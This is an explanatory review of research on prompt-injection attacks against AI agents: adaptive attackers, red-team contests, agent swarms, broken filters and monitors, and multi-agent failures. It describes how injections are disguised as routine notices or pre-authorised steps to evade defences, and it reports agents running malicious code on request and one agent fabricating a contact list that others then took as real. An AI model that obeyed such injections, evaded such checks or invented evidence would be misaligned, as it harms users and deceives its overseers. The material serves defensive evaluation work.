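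An agent can also score well on security because it is not capable enough to complete the attacker's task. In 2024, more capable models were easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones followed the injection but failed at the task. One attacker's goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. Attacks on GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, never achieved both. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, which shows whether the agent can achieve it.

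Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated environments for *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They criticise AgentDojo as static and say that it simply appends attacks to tool outputs. The second criticism seems mistaken, since AgentDojo places the attack text inside realistic content. The first is fairer as a criticism of how people use AgentDojo than of its design. The simulated environment changes as the agent acts, and Debenedetti and colleagues wanted others to add adaptive attacks, but many published results still come from a fixed attack text.

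### From 11% to 81%

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an early test of how much more often attacks succeed when they are adapted to the target. The target was an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded in 11% of cases. Human testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tried them on the ones they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

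Holding tasks back matters because testers who practise on a task may find a wording that works only there. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, where the testers had not practised. A criminal could therefore develop an attack in a mock-up office and use it against a bank's agent. The 70-point gap reflects more than adaptation, because skilled people also wrote the new attacks for one particular model.

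### Why 25 tries raised the average so little

CAISI also looked at five attacker goals, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to a ransom scheme in which the agent steals and deletes the user's files. The average success rate was 57% on a single try. A language model's output varies from run to run, so CAISI tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80%.

That is a surprisingly small increase. If every goal had a 57% chance on each independent try, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be

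0.43^25 ≈ 7 × 10^−10,

or less than one in a billion, and the average would have risen to practically 100%. Some attacks must therefore have had a far lower chance than others. These invented figures match both averages.

| Goal | Success on one try | Success within 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% |
| B | 93% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 100% |
| D | 15% | 98% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

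CAISI found that the actual success rates also differed sharply between goals. Some of this variation may come from the user's task, since the same injection can work while an agent is sorting email and fail while it is checking a calendar.

If testers reset the environment before each try, repeated tries of the same attack are independent and the rule of three applies. An attack that fails all 25 tries probably has no more than about a 12% chance of success per try. Even if the chance is only 1%, an attacker has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries and a 95% chance in 300.

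Suppose a company releases an agent only if the average attack success rate is at most 60%. The agent in the table fails when testers try each attack 25 times, but passes when they try each attack once, even though goal A succeeds almost every time. If goal A is running a malicious program on the user's computer, the agent's perfect resistance to goal E doesn't make up for that. In CAISI's test, running a malicious script was one of the more successful goals and one of the most damaging. A governance threshold should therefore apply to each goal separately, be stricter for more damaging goals, and count success over as many tries as an attacker could make.

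### Replayed attacks rank models in the wrong order

The gap between fixed and adapted attacks has persisted in newer models. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues collected injections from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026 and used them against seven models in 1,024 simulated browsing tasks. They first replayed each injection unchanged. If it failed, a program rewrote it based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives success rates for four of the models. The last two columns separate attacks that only change the agent's answer from attacks that make it take an action, such as changing a file or sending a message.

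| Model | Replayed | Adapted | Adapted, changes an answer | Adapted, causes an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

In tests with replayed attacks, Kimi K2 appears more than three times as safe as Claude Sonnet 5, but it is about three times as vulnerable to adapted attacks. The ranking of industrial alarm detectors similarly depended on the choice of attack.

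The overall rates also depend on the mix of goals, since roughly 70% of the tasks involved changing an answer. GPT-5.5's 65% therefore mostly reflects attacks that mislead the user. The 28.5% rate is more relevant to a company whose agent makes payments, and the 81.4% rate to one whose agent writes summaries.

### A crowd of attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each contestant could write text in one place that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final message that did not reveal it. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes,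 with at least one against every model.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every failed attempt, so they greatly understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. Contestants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario.

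The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. A developer can therefore learn a lot by testing a weak model with attacks that beat a strong one, but very little from the reverse. The exact percentages are less certain, because 44 attacks is a small sample and contestants could carry a successful idea from one model to the next.

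The contest also gave little evidence that more capable models are safer. The correlation between a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, and its attack success rate was −0.31. With 13 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the data are consistent with both no relationship and a moderately strong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, more capable models were more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise advises users to compare models by their security results, since capability is not a consistent guide.

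Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action the agent had to take, so Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message. The bound is reasonable for attackers who know less than the contestants did, but an attacker with more skill or time could exceed it.

### Sixteen agents and a shared whiteboard

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind in November 2026, describes a test with a more persistent attacker. In each of its 100 scenarios, the attacker writes text into a tool's reply to try to make the agent take a harmless but unrelated action. In one, the user is booking a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record certain blood pressure readings. The researchers used harmless actions because a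 model may ignore a harmful instruction when it recognises the harm, and they wanted to know whether it ignores instructions in data at all.

The attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can test 20 texts on the target, so the full budget is 320 queries per scenario. A text earns 0.4 points if the target uses the right tool and up to 0.6 more for the right details. This partial credit guides the search before any attack has succeeded, as the miss distance did in the search for near collisions. The agents post notes on a team whiteboard, see the best texts so far, and start from a library of strategies that worked in earlier runs.

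The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted a swarm run by Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study. The last column extrapolates from the first 150 queries to 320, assuming every query has the same chance of success. For Gemini 4 Argon as the target, that gives 0.87^(320/150), or 74%.

| Target | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget | Extrapolation |
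|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% | 8% |

In CAISI's test, repeating identical attacks succeeded much less often than a constant chance of success per try would predict, because some attacks hardly ever worked. The swarm matched or exceeded the prediction, presumably because it changed its texts when they failed. Against Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded in 13 scenarios with the first 150 queries and in 21 more with the remaining 170. With only 100 scenarios, the difference between 66% and 74% could be due to chance. But successes were not becoming less frequent, so a larger budget would probably have lowered the 66% further.

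The choice of attacker mattered as much as the budget. When any of three weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in all 100 scenarios. From that result, a tester could use the rule of three to conclude that the same attacker would succeed in at most about 3% of similar scenarios, whereas the stronger attacker succeeded in 13%.

The swarm also broke more scenarios when it could learn from earlier ones. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, a swarm that began every scenario with an empty strategy library failed to break 35% of scenarios within 150 queries. A swarm that added successful strategies from earlier scenarios to its library failed on only 5%. The 87% and 66% figures come from swarms with a fixed library, so an attacker that kept learning might have done better.

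The study could also overstate the danger, because an agent that obeys a harmless instruction might still refuse to steal. Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless steps can add up to a harmful act. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they make a ransomware attack. Even so, *BrowseSafe++* showed that an attack's success depends heavily on its goal, so the remaining 34% is not the chance that an attacker could make Gemini 4 Argon empty a bank account.

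In the main test, the researchers also switched off the protections that Google adds around its models, and attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 97 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries. In a smaller test, they left the protections on and attacked the same model in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with harmful goals. A swarm with 25 queries per scenario succeeded in 6 of the 80, and an older automated attack succeeded in 2. The attacker, budget, goals and protections all differed between the two tests, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the difference in results.

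### People and programs

None of these studies tested people and programs against the same model with the same budget. In the closest comparison, the contestants beat Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios with about 320 attempts each, and the swarm beat Gemini 4 Argon in 34% with up to 320. The similarity is largely a coincidence, since the models and scenarios were different and the contestants usually also had to hide the attack from the user. In practice, a developer can rerun a swarm the day after an update, whereas a contest takes weeks.

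Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may be nearing saturation, because fewer than 1% of attacks from the contest platform now work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this figure comes from replaying old attacks, so it does not show what the same people could do by attacking the new models directly.

Finding such people may be getting harder. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Gray Swan, the company that runs the platform, launched a new contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have become much more robust and that fewer people are both able and willing to attack them. The number of participants can also make the effort behind a result look greater than it was. In the earlier contest, one person wrote all 63 versions of an attack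 that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and several models might have looked safer if that person had not taken part.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of an automated attacker's effort. Damianakis and Psounis compared automated attackers using roughly equal amounts of computation, because one attempt by the most demanding attacker used about 24 times as much computation as one by the least demanding. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an attacker trained beforehand on other models succeeded in 84.1% of AgentDojo pairs with 41 attempts each. Another attacker, which started from the fixed attack and kept refining it, succeeded in 68.2% with up to 601 attempts.

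An attacker with a lower success rate can sometimes be more useful to a developer because it finds more weaknesses to repair. The trained attacker had the highest success rate, but more than 99% of its successes used the same persuasion technique, and together they covered 21 of the 34 techniques in the study's classification. A version of *AutoPI* that deliberately tried every technique succeeded in only 42.9% of pairs but covered 31. The trained attacker still gives a better estimate of the worst case.

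Extra effort made little difference against Claude Haiku 5.5. The fixed attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and the best adaptive attackers succeeded in 6, with up to 601 attempts per scenario. Haiku 5.5 may be that robust, or the attackers may have been too weak. *AutoPI* wrote its attacks with Qwen3.6-35B, and the weaker swarms in the Google DeepMind study made no progress against Gemini 4 Argon until a stronger model took over.

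### What a pass mark must specify

A requirement that an agent resist 95% of attacks is too vague to check. To test its checker against injections that would divert a payment, the invoice company might instead require an attacking swarm to fail in all 60 test scenarios. The requirement would name the model the swarm runs on, allow it 320 queries per scenario and let it keep its notes between scenarios. The company would test the system with the same filters and payment limits it will have after release, and would also require the agents to process at least 98% of honest invoices correctly. By the rule of three, a pass would mean that this attacker, starting with the same notes, would probably succeed in no more than 5% of similar scenarios, provided the tested model did not behave differently because the scenarios looked like a test. Attacks with other goals would need their own scenarios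 and limits.

The budget has to cover the attacker's rehearsals as well as the emails a stranger could send the company before somebody noticed. Damianakis and Psounis point out that every failed attempt in the real world risks exposing the attacker. But an attacker can rehearse unobserved on another copy of the same model, or on a more robust one, and then send the company a single email. Rehearsing needs only computing time. CAISI's attacks worked in environments where nobody had practised them, and the contest's best attacks also worked on other models.

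A passing result should also have an expiry date, because a stronger attacker may become available later. Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score at 150 queries when Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, but the same target scored 87% when Gemini 4 Argon ran it.

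## Twelve defences of language models retested with adaptive attacks

Developers who want a model to resist attacks usually add a defence, such as extra instructions, further training or a filter that screens incoming text. The inventors of these defences have often reported attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

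Some of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. The same attack methods work against both. Nasr and colleagues include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the filters they broke is a Google product.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

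Every attack in the study repeats four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores each by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising and updates how it proposes new ones. The supplier who found the invoice company's payment limit in ten probes used the same kind of loop, varying an amount of money instead of a text.

A gradient attack uses the model's internal parameters (white-box access) to compute which changes of wording would make the answer the attacker wants more likely. It works less well on text than on images, because the computed change usually falls between two words and the attacker has to use a real word instead. It is also slow. The best-known version makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to write 20 word fragments. Nasr and colleagues used this kind of attack on only one defence and recommend the other kinds.

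In a reinforcement learning attack, one language model learns to attack another. It gets five tries per session and sees the target's response and a score after each. After 32 sessions, the training algorithm adjusts the attacking model's parameters to make high-scoring texts more likely. In a search attack, the attacking model stays unchanged, and a program shows it a few earlier texts with their scores and asks for variations, up to 800 queries per scenario. The program stores texts of different lengths and styles separately so that one early success does not displace other approaches. For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

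Scoring is the hardest step to automate. A search that received only a success or failure signal would be random until its first success, so a separate model read each response and rated the attempt from 1 to 10. But an attacker optimises for the score itself. Against one defence, the learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

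### Fixed and adapted attacks side by side

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace tests. The last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
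| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | hidden check | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The two prompting defences gave this model little protection even against the fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues also report a fixed-attack success rate as low as 1% for such defences, but that figure reflects two defences at once, because Spotlighting was used with Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The adaptive search still succeeded in 99% of cases. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both focus the model on the user's task. Successful attacks often presented the harmful action as a step the task required, so a reminder of the task did not rule it out. A third prompting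 defence, RPO, adds wording optimised to prevent jailbreaks, but the learning attacker succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

Defences that train the model on known attacks did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two other defences of this type, the learning attacker succeeded every time. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks, but not necessarily new ones. In image recognition, where researchers had found the same problem years earlier, training helped only when it kept generating new attacks against the model.

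Two defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably interfered. The learning attacker found texts that let the model repeat the word but still made the target carry out a different task, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the data rather than the user. A search that used no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. A search that used information about how MELON works produced injections that took effect only when the task was not a summary, and succeeded in 95%.

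GPT-5 Mini held out better than these figures suggest. The fixed attack never worked on it, and the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, a difference too large to be due to chance with about 80 scenarios. The paper's conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness is therefore fair for the other three models compared, but not for GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have broken it too.

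The attacks have since become outdated. Kurakin and colleagues, who attacked Gemini models with a swarm of agents, write that the best current models largely withstand earlier attackers of this kind. Most researchers keep their attackers' code private because they fear misuse, and the one openly available attacker that could be rerun had a very low success rate even on the previous generation of models.

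### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). The comparison favours the contestants, since up to 500 of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, so restarting it several times would probably have raised its total.

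Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was about as good as a capable individual, and the crowd's advantage probably came largely from its size and variety. A company that can't organise a contest could get some of that variety by running several different attacking programs.

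### Why a lower threshold does not rescue a filter

A filter scores each text on how much it resembles an attack and blocks those above a threshold. If attacks get through, the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Suppose the invoice company puts such a filter in front of its checker, with scores from 0 to 1. These figures are invented.

| Threshold | Honest invoices blocked, per 1,000 | Crude injection, score 0.97 | Injection worded like a payment note, score 0.35 |
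|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | blocked | passes |
| 0.5 | 20 | blocked | passes |
| 0.3 | 80 | blocked | blocked |

Legitimate invoices contain instructions too, such as a request to quote an order number or use a new account. The more closely an injection resembles these instructions, the more legitimate invoices the company must block to stop it. A threshold of 0.3 blocks 8% of legitimate invoices, and an attacker can still get through by finding a wording that scores 0.25. If a legitimate supplier and a fraudster send exactly the same sentence about a new bank account, no threshold can separate the two, because the difference is who owns the account.

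Many of the successful injections in the study were of this kind. They read like routine office notices, with no obvious harm and no attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the filters could not have flagged them without raising many more false alarms, and the filters already raised too many. With PIGuard, which stopped the most attacks, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary work but let almost all the adapted attacks through.

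Lowering the alarm threshold limits the damage an undetected attack can do at a chemical plant, but not the damage an undetected prompt injection can do, because an injection that a detector scores at 0.2 can transfer as much money as one it scores at 0.9.

### Letting the attacker see the score

In the tests of the four filters, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its decision to block or pass. With the scores, an attacker can see which blocked attempts came closest to passing. If three wordings score 0.97, 0.81 and 0.58 against a threshold of 0.5, the attacker knows to develop the third, whereas the decisions alone would show only that all three failed.

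The published success rates may therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve without the score. But keeping the score secret offers limited protection. An attacker can obtain three of the four filters, all except the proprietary Model Armor, and compute their scores privately. The contestants saw only the agent's reasoning and actions and whether they had succeeded, and nobody told them that a defence might be in place. They still produced 123 successful injections against the filters in the strictest setting.

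Nasr and colleagues nevertheless recommend filters as one part of a defence, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

### A filter that looks for three strings

Filtering is easier when the defender knows exactly what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. The defences had to keep these out of the chatbot's replies. The attacker was a program acting as the user, which made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and built on whatever had worked best.

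Rules telling the model never to reveal credentials gave way in round 49. A two-layer filter on incoming messages had already failed in round 39. The defence that lasted longest placed the security rules at both the beginning and the end of the instructions. After 25 rounds it had leaked only a fragment of its instructions, but in round 277 it broke down almost completely. The output filter, a piece of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. The lower figure may refer to each of the two configurations that included the filter.)

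The perfect result is less informative than it looks, because the experiment and the filter detected leaks in much the same way, by searching the reply for exact matches. A reply that spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in code would have passed the filter, and the experiment would have recorded no leak. Because the attacker relied on the same score, nothing would have steered it towards such a reply. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding and paraphrase can defeat exact matching. The test shows only that no wording the attacker tried stopped the code from blocking an exact match, as one would expect from how the code works.

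The conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs qualifying, because no complete secret leaked when the researchers combined all the defences and removed only the output filter. In that test, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30. The team works partly for Swept AI, which sells security tests, and the paper recommends the company's product.

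### When the outside check is itself a model

Moving a check out of the agent helps little if an attacker can fool the check too. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a sanitizer, a language model that rewrites everything a tool returns and leaves out suspected injections so that hidden instructions don't reach the agent. None of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it. The researchers then attacked it in three stages, moving to the next only when the previous one had failed. They did the same to PromptArmor, a defence that uses a model to find and delete injections. The table shows how much each stage added to the attack success rate in AgentDojo's chat workspace.

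| Defence | Standard fixed attack | Seven deceptive templates | Adaptive rewriting, 10 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came from templates the researchers had written in advance, so a better list of fixed attacks would have exposed them. More than half of the sanitizer's failures appeared only when the attacker adapted. Testers can save effort by trying a good list of fixed attacks first, then using the adaptive attacker on the cases where those attacks fail.

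### Checking actions instead of words

Nasr and colleagues left out one class of defences because most of their attacks could not have succeeded against it. These defences decide which tools to use before the agent reads any outside text, so a sentence in an email cannot add a payment to the plan. They suit only some tasks, since an agent asked to follow the instructions in an email, for example, cannot plan every step before reading it.

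Other systems let the agent plan as it goes, but they check each action just before it happens. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have tested such systems mainly with fixed attacks, the method that made the earlier defences look strong. Their protocol, published in June, calls for an attacker that knows the rules and optimises its wording against them. The attacker should also try to falsify the labels that record where data came from, trick a human into approving an action, and extract information through indirect signs such as error messages. Testers should report the attack success rate, the share of user tasks completed, how often the system asks a human for approval, and the extra computation.

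The first run covered a small part of this programme. The team tested Progent, which is meant to block tool calls that its rules do not permit. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them and can relax them as the agent works. The attack targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, tailored attack |
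|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Chat workspace | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most attacks, and the tailored attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. But an attacker can use whichever attack works better in each environment. The success rate is then 3.7% at the bank and 10.8% in the chat workspace, and the average is 4.8% rather than 2.6%.

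The tailored attack was also not fully adaptive, because the researchers wrote one template with Progent in mind and did not change it when it failed. The agent was a small, weak model, Qwen2.5-7B. No injection in the office succeeded against it even without a defence, but Progent still cut the share of completed tasks there from 56% to 29%. Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, but they describe the result as preliminary and say that a stronger attack might succeed.

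Even a perfect check on actions would miss an injection that only makes the agent write a misleading summary. Approval rules, which send some actions to a human, have also faced mostly fixed attacks so far.

### Pop-ups that look harmless

Some attacks on web-browsing agents show no harmful text on the screen. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed pop-ups on copies of ten websites. Each pop-up displayed an ordinary message, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to an attacker's page or started a download. The defences had to prevent the agent from entering text in a fake login form, granting a permission or downloading the file. An adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could change the pop-up's wording and the pages' appearance over up to ten rounds.

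The study tests two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. Averaged over all the defences, adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both. That average is weak evidence of how much adapting helped, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups. Averaging the published results for each defence gives the fixed attack a success rate of about 81% against agents with the list and 78% against agents with screenshots only.

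Adapting the attack made a large difference where a defence had seemed to work. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, held the fixed attack's success rate to 15.9% for agents with the list, but the adaptive attack raised it to 80.6%. Nearly all SnapGuard's alarms had come from an image-complexity test, which the attack pages happened to trigger because their plain borders fell below its threshold. DeAction, which asks a model whether each action fits the user's task, did better, with the rate rising only from 70.4% to 74.1%. But it also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

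Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell from 87.0% to zero for agents with the list and from 91.5% to zero for agents with screenshots only. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for agents with the list and to 38.9% for those with screenshots only, apparently because the detector had learned to flag pop-ups in general. The starting rates of 87.0% and 91.5% were measured on the fixed pages, so the drop to zero is little evidence of how the retrained detector would perform against an attacker that adapts to it.

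### What an attacker can afford

One could object that an attacker with unlimited resources makes every defence look useless. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give the example of two models, one that complies with a harmful request immediately and one that complies only on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as complete failures, although the second takes ten times the effort to attack. Real attackers have limited budgets and choose profitable attacks, so a defender may succeed by making attacks too expensive, even if they remain possible.

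To succeed half the time, a gradient attack needed 20 times as many arithmetic operations against a model with 7 billion parameters as against a related one with half a billion. Another attack, which tries ready-made disguises for the request, took much less computation and needed only 2.8 times as many operations against the larger model. An attacker would choose the attack that takes less computation, so the larger model's advantage in practice is closer to 2.8 than to 20. Even 2.8 may be too high, because the count includes the target model's own computation, which an attacker does not have to supply when somebody else runs the model.

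Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computing power it takes to break them. Security researchers traditionally assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the weakness of a particular attacker. They accept defences that enough computation could break, such as encryption, but only if the amount needed is beyond current technology, which rules out a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors.

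The paper's measurements support its conclusion better than the principle of an attacker with unlimited resources does, because the search rarely needed anything like unlimited resources. In the AgentDojo tests, half of the successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took no more than 13 queries without a defence and no more than 46 with PIGuard, the most resistant filter. Unlimited resources also do not defeat every defence. If an agent fixes its plan before opening an email, no rewording of the email can add a payment to that plan.

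Cost still matters for defences that only slow an attacker down. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-27B about tenfold. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, not counting failed attempts. That might deter a chatbot prankster, but it would not deter the supplier who collects $4,990 per false invoice, especially if the same wording works on other companies that use the model. The victim may also not notice the attack, since the agent still completed its user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks in one set of tests.

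## Groups of agents: false information that spreads between them

When several agents share the work, much of what each agent reads comes from the others rather than from strangers, and the agent is usually meant to act on those messages. At the invoice company, the payer has to accept the checker's messages to pay anyone.

Suppose testers test the company's two agents separately, using an invoice with a false note that the supplier has changed banks. The payer ignores the note because it takes instructions only from the checker. The checker accepts the note and reports the new account as verified, but no money moves because the checker can't make transfers. A test that counts stolen money records no failure for either agent. When the two agents run together, the payer acts on the checker's report and sends the money to the fraudster.

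Agents may also be less cautious with one another than with people. According to *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious program when another agent asked it to, even without a jailbreak. But a group does not always make an attack easier. In a group chat described in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent gave away a secret, but the other two did not repeat it. In a second set-up, where a main agent directed several others, a malicious prompt failed in all five trials when the attacker sent it once and succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance.

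### The contact list that did not exist

An error can do lasting damage once an agent has stored it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents treat one another's output as established fact, how repetition makes a claim look better supported, and how agents save unverified claims and reuse them.

False information can spread between agents without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. While four agents were organising an event, one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that it had made up. When asked to look up the list, a Claude model created an empty file with a suitable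 name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real and searched for it for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Adding another agent to check the work gives less protection than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At the invoice company, a second checker that consulted the same false record would probably approve the same false invoice.

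Reid and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. They recommend running all the agents together, configured as they will be deployed, for many rounds, because these failures take time to develop. Similarly, testing with only two aircraft missed the loop of conflicting messages between three.

### One number for a whole group

A developer who runs such a test needs a way to detect problems. One candidate is the control chart, which tracks a running statistic against alarm limits set from normal operation. Factories use it to detect when a process has changed. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts the method to groups of agents and then tests whether an attacker can evade it.

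The simulation has five agents that answer 50 questions from memory. The correct answers to 40 of the questions never change. The other ten answers, which could be about something like the weather, each have a 4% chance of changing at every step. At the start, each answer is in only one agent's memory. At every step, each agent picks another at random, asks it five questions and stores the replies. When an agent looks up an answer, it gives extra weight to recent entries so that it can replace outdated information.

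The statistic summarises how the group's answers change:

1. At each step, the researchers put the questions to every agent and convert the answers into lists of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers.
2. They measure how much the answers differ between agents and between steps, and place every agent at every step on a line so that the distances match these differences as closely as possible.
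3. They compare the positions of the whole group at different steps, and place the steps themselves on a second line in the same way.

The position of step t on the second line is the statistic, φ_t. The chart raises an alarm if φ_t lies outside the limits

μ_t ± k × σ_t,

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the statistic over a reference period, and k sets how far it may stray.

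The researchers first calculated the limits from steps 100 to 300 and kept them fixed. The chart then gave repeated false alarms because the agents kept learning new answers and the group drifted from its earlier state. When the researchers instead recalculated the limits at every step, using the previous 200 steps, the statistic mostly stayed within them.

### A fast attack and a slow one

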